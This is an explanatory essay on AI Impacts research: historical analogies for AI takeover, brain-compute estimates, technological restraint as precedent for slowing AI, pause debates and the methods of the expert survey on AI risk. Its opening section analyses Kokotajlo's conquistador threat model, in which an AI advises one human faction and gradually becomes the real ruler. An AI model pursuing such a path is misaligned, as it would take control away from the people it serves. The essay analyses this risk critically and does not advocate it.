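In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three examples from the early sixteenth century to argue that AI would not need to be more powerful than all of humanity to take control. The basic case for existential risk left this question open.

| Commander | European force | What he took | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
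| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | Aztec Empire | Cities that resented Aztec rule, then smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca Empire | Civil war and plague |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Key ports around the Indian Ocean | Local conflicts, but no plague or civil war |

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for the conquests but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the Europeans' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy gained through earlier conquests. For example, Pizarro may have copied Cortés's method of taking an emperor hostage. The conquerors also succeeded despite knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting among themselves. An AI might likewise need only a moderate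 advantage over people, not miraculous weapons.

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease largely explained the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. Barnett answered that a society with such losses may be unable to act together at all. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

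The order of events in Mexico partly supports him, since Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox spread, but it doesn't show that Cortés would have won the final battle without the epidemic. Afonso's success had nothing to do with plague, but he seized ports rather than whole empires, and his ships were better than his enemies'.

Local allies are a bigger problem for describing these events as conquests by tiny forces. Cortés's final attack on the Aztec capital involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a commenter pointed out after a talk by Kokotajlo that native peoples were often hostile to one another and sought allies against the strongest local power. On this account, Cortés joined a regional war and emerged as the dominant power. The Spanish also left most local rulers in place for years,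 and direct control took much longer.

Kokotajlo's own explanation is compatible with this. He describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. He suggests that an AI could similarly advise one human faction in a conflict with another and gradually become the real ruler of the winning side.

The conquests therefore refute the claim that a group must start out stronger than everyone it will rule, since one clear counterexample is enough. They can't be used to estimate how likely an AI takeover is, because Kokotajlo chose successful commanders. He acknowledged in the talk that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions in the Americas found little and died out. Also, no conqueror has taken over the whole world.

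The cases also differ greatly. The Aztecs had no experience of Europeans before Cortés arrived, whereas people build AI systems, test them and own the computers they run on. On the other hand, an AI can copy itself, while Cortés had to wait for reinforcements to arrive by ship. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the analogy shows one way a takeover could happen but not how likely it is.

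### Birds, butterflies and aircraft

AI Impacts has also compared human engineering with evolution to learn how artificial minds might compare with brains. In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, Ronny Fernandez examined two animals and nine machines. The table gives some of his results on two measures of efficiency.

| Flyer | Weight × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
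|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a record-breaking model plane | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

The post *Flights of wonder* summed up its results with "Evolution mostly won", but how clearly evolution won depends on whether the measure of efficiency includes weight as well as distance. With weight included, the albatross is two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. By distance alone, the butterfly is 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine, the model plane, mostly because the butterfly weighs only about half a gram. The 747 is more efficient than the butterfly once weight is included.

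Applying this result to minds means assuming that evolution improved thinking under the same pressure to save energy, and that engineers will be about as far behind evolution. AI Impacts treats the flight data as weak evidence even about flight, because the sample is small and neither the animals evolved nor the machines were built only for efficiency. For example, a 747 also has to carry hundreds of people quickly, and an albatross also has to feed and breed.

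Even if AI turns out to be less energy-efficient than brains, that may not limit its abilities much. The Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross for its weight, but it flew, and later aircraft were much faster than any bird. Developers can give a machine far more power than an animal could get from food. The comparison is therefore better evidence about AI's running costs than about its abilities.

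### The brain as a communications network

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares the brain with computers by how fast they move information internally. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of connections in a network along which a computer can send a signal each second. AI Impacts chose this measure because moving information is often a tighter constraint on large computers than calculation, and probably on brains too. The estimate for the brain is

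signals per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

A brain has about 180 to 320 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The published result of 18 to 640 trillion signals per second implies an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 times per second, so most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate.

The best supercomputer in late 2014, Sequoia, managed 23 trillion traversed edges per second, which was within the estimated range for a brain. At the prices of the time, matching a brain would have cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that prices fell tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost down to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

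The calculation treats one signal in the benchmark as equivalent to one neuron firing across one synapse, and leaves out communication inside neurons. A neuron also has thousands of connections, while a point in the benchmark network has about 32. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because the work depends mainly on the total number of connections.

Using the price to forecast human-level AI requires a more important assumption, that hardware is the main thing missing. Sequoia is evidence against this. It may have matched a brain's communication in 2014, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. The estimate is more useful as a rough minimum for a computer that simulates a brain's connections and firing. Today's leading AI systems don't copy the brain neuron by neuron, so they could need more or less communication than a brain, and their success doesn't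 confirm the forecast.

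## Technologies people chose not to build, and what they say about slowing AI

Historical cases can also help answer whether people have to build dangerous AI at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objected that people who feared extinction from AI were often willing to spend years on the extremely hard problem of making superhuman AI safe, but dismissed slowing AI down as too hard to consider. She thought people should be equally ambitious about both. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was a good idea, but was more confident that people should think about it before ruling it out.

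She used "slowing down" to mean slower progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier projects to safer ones, or a halt to some kinds of work until people have good reason to think them safe. She expected any delay to be temporary but thought even a year or two could be valuable, because safety researchers would have more time, and politics and public opinion might change.

Grace thought the dismissal of slowing AI rested on an assumption that people eventually build whatever is possible and profitable. Her counterexamples were technologies that seemed valuable but that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.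 Her list also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, some weapons, and the experiments that biologists gave up around the Asilomar conference. These were guesses, and she acknowledged that some of the weapons may not be useful.

Grace took part of her list from Matthijs Maas, whose essay *Paths Untaken* also draws lessons for AI from the history of technological restraint. Maas considers both how common restraint is and how to recognize it. Restraint is easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. But people also abandon technologies that are useless or too difficult, and those cases aren't evidence of restraint. Grace's list mainly addresses the risk of overlooking cases. Ruling out the useless technologies requires estimating how much people gave up, which AI Impacts later tried to do.

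### When racing makes sense

A common objection to slowing down is that a less careful country or company would win. Grace replied that the situation may not be an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built.

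Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. The table shows the first player's average result.

| First player | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Holds back | −10 | 0 |

Building is always better if *p* is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. In between, each player should do what the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Grace's example, with *p* at 50%, is in this middle range.

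She made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely worse than the loss she assigned to it. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%, but the upper one stays at 90%. A player who holds back while the other builds faces the same risk of disaster and also loses the contest. So caring more about extinction makes mutual restraint easier to maintain, but in this game it gives no extra reason to stop while a rival continues.

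Grace also built a model in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety. In one case, the rival does no safety work, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a player's safety work is half as useful to the rival as to the player. A player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning the race but makes the rival's AI half safe, which lowers the risk to 3.5% if risk falls in proportion to safety work. Putting everything into safety was the better choice in this case, even though Grace also assumed that the rival might spoil an otherwise good outcome. She thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuition that one must obviously race.

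She pointed out that coordination often happens without a treaty. People avoid eating sand, for example, without anyone organizing it, because hardly anyone wants to eat sand. If AI is very dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence for this.

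### Choosing and valuing the cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to study cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it might hurt strangers would count, but one that drops it because it might lose money would not. Researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to investigate.

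Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies in early 2023. The table gives the rough estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Who held back | Starting date | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | 1974 or 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
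| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and research ethics committees | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

The researchers looked specifically for examples of restraint, so these cases can't show how common restraint is. AI Impacts also lists plausible cases it hasn't investigated, including airships, nuclear explosives for construction, and chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

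### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants supply steady electricity with little carbon and almost no air pollution. Heninger's study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), contrasts France with three countries that held back from building them. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a large building program without public or parliamentary debate, and by 2023 nuclear plants produced 70% of the country's electricity.

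Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. A later government called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned new reactors. But 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

Fukushima also led the German government to phase out nuclear power, and the last German plants closed in April 2023. Japan has confirmed one death from the accident's radiation. One study of the German decision estimated that closing half the plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and killed 1,100 people a year through added air pollution. It estimated the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion a year.

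The United States never decided to give up nuclear power. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and local campaigns like theirs grew into national organizations. These groups did not win nationally, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By early 2023 only two reactors begun after 1978 were nearing completion, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

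Heninger estimated the American cost by assuming that under different rules nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it would replace a fifth of the country's 4 billion megawatt-hours a year:

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

Replacing that much coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths and $30 billion in climate damage a year. But coal supplied only 20% of American electricity in 2022, so this would mean replacing every coal plant in the country. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, and the switch would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

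Heninger could not tell whether the American nuclear slowdown was a deliberate strategy by opponents or an accident of how regulators worked, so Germany and Italy are better examples of deliberate restraint. All three countries show that restraint can last for decades, but it can weaken when demand grows. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to supply power for AI.

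### Geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of geoengineering would put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. In his study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century. Most of that benefit would be spread across the world, so a single large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself for a similar price or less by building levees. The temptation for any one decision-maker is therefore far smaller than the total in the table suggests.

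Scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published on it. Researchers had been publishing one or two papers a year on the subject, but by 2009 this had risen to more than fifty. They tried twice to run outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made it hard to fund. Environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, also persuaded advisory committees and governments to block specific experiments.

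Large countries are unwilling to use the technology without experiments that measure its risks, but opponents object to the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe. Governments also lose little by waiting, because global warming is not yet very costly and the particles would work within months or years. The case shows that a small number of people can hold back research, but not that a country would give up trillions of dollars, since no country has faced that choice yet.

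### Challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect healthy volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and get results sooner. AI Impacts dates the restraint on challenge trials to 1974, when an American law created committees to review the ethics of research. These committees are likely to be blamed if a trial harms volunteers, but not if a useful trial never happens. Challenge trials have a good safety record. According to IFP, an American think tank, a review of trials from 1980 to 2023 found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants.

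In March 2020 several academics proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, and Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports that more than 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have made vaccines available more than a month sooner. Its estimate that they could have saved up to a million lives depends on that time saving.

*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) gives reasons to doubt that challenge trials would have sped up vaccine development. Before a challenge trial can test a vaccine, researchers have to grow a suitable strain of the virus to medical standards, find secure facilities, get approvals and work out a safe dose. Estimates for this preparation ranged from a few months to more than a year. Meanwhile, the US government spent over $18 billion on testing and manufacturing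 vaccines, and the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials got results quickly. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials in late July 2020 and had authorized vaccines by December.

Johnson & Johnson started later and feared that the virus might become too rare for an ordinary trial, so in August it was paying for a challenge strain, but it finished its ordinary trial before the strain was ready. The National Institutes of Health also had a strain made, which arrived after regulators had authorized the first vaccines. Only Britain went ahead with a challenge trial, in March 2021, after calculating that the highest-risk volunteer it would accept had a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying.

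Ethics and public trust mattered, particularly to the National Institutes of Health, but on this account the companies gave up very little. Decades of caution might explain some of the delay, because they had left few people with the experience or materials to prepare quickly. AI Impacts cites a count of at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, compared with 6,000 clinical trials of all kinds of interventions for COVID-19 alone. But this doesn't justify the figure of up to a million lives, which depends on a time saving that Rosenheck thinks challenge trials could hardly have achieved. This is the weakest of the three examples of a resisted temptation.

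### What carries over to AI

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023, later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*), Korzekwa concluded that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. For example, a chief executive who merely suggested building a reactor that broke safety rules would seriously risk their reputation. Scientists have particular influence early on, because the public and politicians defer to what looks like their official view. Opponents cite memorable accidents for decades, but the public's reaction to an accident is hard to steer. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that the world should abandon nuclear power, though they might have demanded better reactors instead.

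Korzekwa thought the greatest weakness of the cases was that it is unclear who could have profited. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but a power company can't charge for it, whereas an AI company can sell its product directly. Belrose, who opposes a pause, adds that the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent because AI would give a far greater military advantage. The best reply to this strong objection is that some countries did give up gains, as Germany did when it accepted higher electricity costs by closing its nuclear reactors. But those costs were a few billion dollars a year, and no government believed that closing its reactors would let a rival dominate it.

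Another objection is that in many of these cases people never decided to forgo the technology, because regulation simply made it too slow or expensive. This would not trouble Grace, who argued that regulators who understand little about a technology can still slow it down, since obstructing something takes much less knowledge than making it work. That answer is good enough if the only goal is delay, but it is weaker if the goal is to stop a particular dangerous system while safe ones continue. AI is harder to regulate that precisely than nuclear power, because inspectors can easily recognize a reactor under construction, while a data center training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

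Restraint can also be incomplete. A Chinese scientist edited the genes of human babies despite a strong international norm against it, although he went to prison, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons. Incomplete restraint does limited damage in the case of nuclear power, since France's reactors don't undo whatever Italy gained by closing its own. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would be inadequate. Incomplete restraint could still give people more time, which is mostly what Grace hoped for.

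The cases also differ from AI in their stage of development. The taboo on geoengineering held back a tiny field, whereas AI already employs many thousands of researchers. When countries stopped building reactors, engineers stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so limiting the use of reactors also slowed their development. Limits on use may not slow AI in the same way, because Anthropic's models already do research inside the company, and a limit on public releases would not stop them from helping to build their successors.

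### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that slowing AI could be worse than doing nothing. Safety researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on, and in her view they achieved little before such models existed. A pause would also push work into secret projects and countries with looser rules. Computers would keep improving during the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended, which might cause the sudden jump that safety researchers fear.

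The size of this jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate, computing power per dollar rises by only about 15% in six months and 7% in three. Companies could also make the jump larger by stockpiling chips during a pause, but Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes restricting the supply of chips. AI Impacts subtracts the years that passed when it measures discontinuities, so even a large jump after a long pause might not count as one, though people would still have to deal with the new systems all at once.

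Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviews the debate in which Belrose took part. Alexander reports that nobody in it defended a simple six-month pause. One proposal was to wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study, and then pause for slightly less time than rivals would need to catch up with the leader. This proposal answers much of Belrose's argument, but it requires people to know when danger is near and how far behind the rivals are. Another proposal was to pause until a regulator is in place. Alexander thinks regulators predictably prevent much that is good as well as harm, and that this is a reasonable tradeoff if the harm is human extinction.

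Belrose also doubted that countries would agree to a worldwide pause, and feared that enforcing one would require something close to a global tyranny. David Manheim answered that countries have limited some weapons, banned ozone-destroying chemicals and prevented human cloning without creating a world government. Alexander agreed that tyranny was unlikely, since the usual problem with treaties is that countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work.

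Manheim came to think that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. People who expect AI to be fairly easy to make safe see only downsides to a pause, while people who expect it to be hard are willing to accept the side effects. Grace had considered similar arguments for letting AI move fast and thought they could support either moving fast or slowing down. One of Belrose's arguments has weakened since 2023. She worried that a pause would leave researchers with nothing better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but a pause now would leave them with far more capable models to study.

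### The calls of 2026

People in the AI industry are now asking for something like what Grace proposed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

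This is close to a direct test of Grace's guess about convincing the leaders of AI companies. So far their agreement has not produced an obvious slowdown. Google kept releasing new versions of Gemini 4 after the September call, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The leaders may be in the middle range of Grace's game, where each would hold back if the others did but nobody wants to stop alone. If so, they need a way to be sure that the others will hold back too, so asking the government for rules makes sense.

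Amodei proposed such rules in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait is short enough to largely avoid the hardware accumulation that worries Belrose, and it applies to AI's use inside companies, which a limit on public releases would not cover. But it is much milder than the restraint in AI Impacts' cases, which lasted decades.

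David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The American nuclear case makes the charge plausible, because rules that raise costs enough can keep almost everyone from building. The danger could still be real, since a rule can protect both the public and the companies that asked for it.

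The dispute could also become partisan, as environmental protection did in the United States. In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Heninger found that Americans are unusually divided by party on the environment, compared with other issues, other countries and earlier decades, and concluded that this was not inevitable. The lesson for people who want to slow AI is to build support in both parties before either makes opposition part of its identity.

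That support is still limited in Congress, which had passed none of the major proposals to regulate advanced AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it immediately, those measures would start in mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

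## How the survey of AI researchers is run and who answers it

AI Impacts has run four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks AI researchers how dangerous AI is and how soon it will surpass people. Whether slowing AI is worthwhile depends partly on the answers to these questions. News coverage often reports only the median (middle) estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, which is 5%. That figure represents the field's views only if the researchers who answered resemble those who did not.

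AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people responded to the survey in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the 2023 round was larger. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016. The 2023 round was larger than the 2022 round because AI Impacts invited more people. In 2022 it wrote to only a random half of the authors at two conferences, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey.

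### From a list of papers to 2,778 answers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 round in detail in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They then searched for these researchers' email addresses. The table shows how many people remained at each stage.

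| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Authors' names | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Reached the end | 2,650 |

The 15% response rate is the 2,778 people who answered something divided by the 18,459 whose addresses worked.

AI Impacts first ran a pilot with two groups of about a thousand people each, offering one group $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Depending on their country, people could take the reward as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The survey took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts announced it in advance, sent at least four reminders and closed it on October 24, less than two weeks after the first invitations. In 2022, 8–9%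 of people responded to the first invitation, and reminders roughly doubled that.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so it was not completely neutral. In 2022, Grace tried different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, although she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

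The team has kept most questions the same since 2016 so that answers from different years are comparable. To test new questions, it asked AI researchers and students to take the survey while explaining aloud how they interpreted each question and reached an answer. The team also registered its analysis plan for the 2023 data in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because of its result.

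### Why few people see each question

AI Impacts has more questions than anyone would answer in 16 minutes, so it shows most questions to only a random 5–50% of respondents. For example, each person was given four of 39 tasks and forecast when AI would be able to do each one, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Random assignment also lets the team word a question in several ways and check whether the wording changes the answers.

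Of the respondents, 2,637 people, or 95%, answered one of three versions of the question about extinction. A version with no time limit got 1,321 answers, one about losing control of AI got 661, and one about the next hundred years got 655. The low count for that last version has led some readers to think that most respondents skipped the questions about extinction. A separate question, about how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was answered by 2,704 people, or 97%.

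On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when AI could replace AI researchers, had a 90% response rate. Showing a question to fewer people makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 655 answers, the share of respondents who hold a given view is usually within about four percentage points of what it would be if a very large number of similar people had answered, and with 250 answers, within about six.

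The team also discarded incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as a forecast that AI was less likely to be able to do a task within 20 years than within 10. These removals affected at most about 8% of the forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones.

### The objections in *Scientific American*

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon afterward. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people worried about existential risk, and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher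 at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected the survey attracted junior people and people eager to be heard. She also criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES.

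Grace answered many such criticisms in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The criticisms concern people who might have changed the result by quitting the survey partway, by never starting it, or by writing its questions.

### People who left partway through

In 2023, 95% of the people who answered anything reached the last page, so dropout can't have had much effect. Grace calculated the worst case. If 1,000 respondents are ranked from least to most concerned, the median is roughly the 500th person's answer. If the 50 least concerned left before the end, that person would be 450th out of 950, at about the 47th percentile. If the least concerned 5% of those remaining then skipped the extinction question, the same person would be about 402nd out of 902, at about the 45th percentile.

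The true median would therefore be the answer that now appears at the 47th or 45th percentile. Both answers are still 5%, because so many people gave exactly that number. This calculation assumes everyone who left was less concerned than everyone who stayed, which is very unlikely.

Grace's defense on this point is much weaker for the 2022 survey than for the 2023 one. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, and 559 of 738 answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. In the same worst case, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the answers.

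### People who never started

The people who never took part are 85% of the total, so a worst-case calculation of their effect on the results is uninformative. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero whatever the respondents said. One can only look for signs that respondents and non-respondents differ.

The survey had a 15% response rate. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A commenter in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* found this unconvincing, since few surveys pay so well, and pointed out that some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. A rate as low as 15% leaves more room for bias, even if it is typical for a large survey, but whether there is any bias depends on why people didn't answer.

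About 82% of the people with working addresses never opened the survey, so its questions cannot have put them off. Another 492 people, presumably including Dietterich, opened it but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invited person, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

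These differences matter only if the groups also hold different opinions. Researchers in industry and academia both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a higher median, 10%, so underrepresenting them would make the overall result too low.

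Mitchell was right that senior researchers answer less often. Seniority measured by citations made little difference to the results, since 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. But only 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field did so. If this group was underrepresented, the overall figure is slightly too high.

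Her point about the ethics conferences is harder to check. In 2023, authors at the two original conferences and the four added venues gave very similar answers, and their average forecasts for human-level performance on all tasks were only about three months apart. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so this does not show how ethics researchers would have answered. They would probably be a small part of a list of 20,000, and leaving them out affects the survey's value as evidence about AI ethics more than it affects the median.

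### Whether worried researchers answered more often

The most serious suspicion is that people answered because they were worried about AI. Grace agrees that researchers who work on existential risk are probably more likely to take part, and a few have written to check that their colleagues received an invitation. But she thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and people who work on the subject would almost certainly choose that answer.

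Her strongest evidence comes from the respondents who had thought least about the subject. Those who chose "very little" or "a little" had discussed it a few times at most and are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, so including more of them would raise the average, but they are not the reason the median is 5%.

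The paper also reports a much larger gap, with 71% of people who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures do not fit the rest of the data. Only 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more, so with the group sizes printed beside the figures, almost nobody in the middle group could have given more than 10%.

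Some people may decline the survey because they dislike it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as advocacy for slowing AI. Grace took this as a hint that about 10% of non-respondents might have similar reasons, though she thought that unlikely.

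Christiano, AI Impacts' co-founder, asked critics in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* how large they thought the bias was. He reasoned that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, a view held by 40% of respondents might be held by about 20% of researchers. He considered a threefold or even twofold effect implausible when people knew only that the survey was about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences were around 1.5-fold, and he expected any effect of opinion to be about that size.

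The published figures allow a similar test of the 5% median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the true share is under half, the median is below 5%. The table shows the share under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Respondents are representative | 58% |
| All who had thought "a great deal" gave at least 5%, and are left out | 53% |
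| A tenth of non-respondents stayed away and would all have given less than 5% | 53% |
| The 492 who opened the survey and answered nothing would all have given less than 5% | 49% |
| People who would give at least 5% were 1.5 times as likely to respond | 48% |
| They were twice as likely to respond | 41% |
| They were three times as likely to respond | 31% |

The exact median is therefore more sensitive to selection effects than Grace's replies suggest. A selection effect of about 1.4-fold would push it below 5%, and Christiano considered an effect of that size possible. The broader finding, that concern extends well beyond a few activists, is much less sensitive. Even with a threefold effect, nearly a third of AI researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

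Strong self-selection can have a far larger effect than anything in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was in the 40–60% range. They were a different population and answered more than two years later, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap between their answers and ESPAI's. Still, the gap suggests that people with a strong interest in AI risk do not dominate the ESPAI sample.

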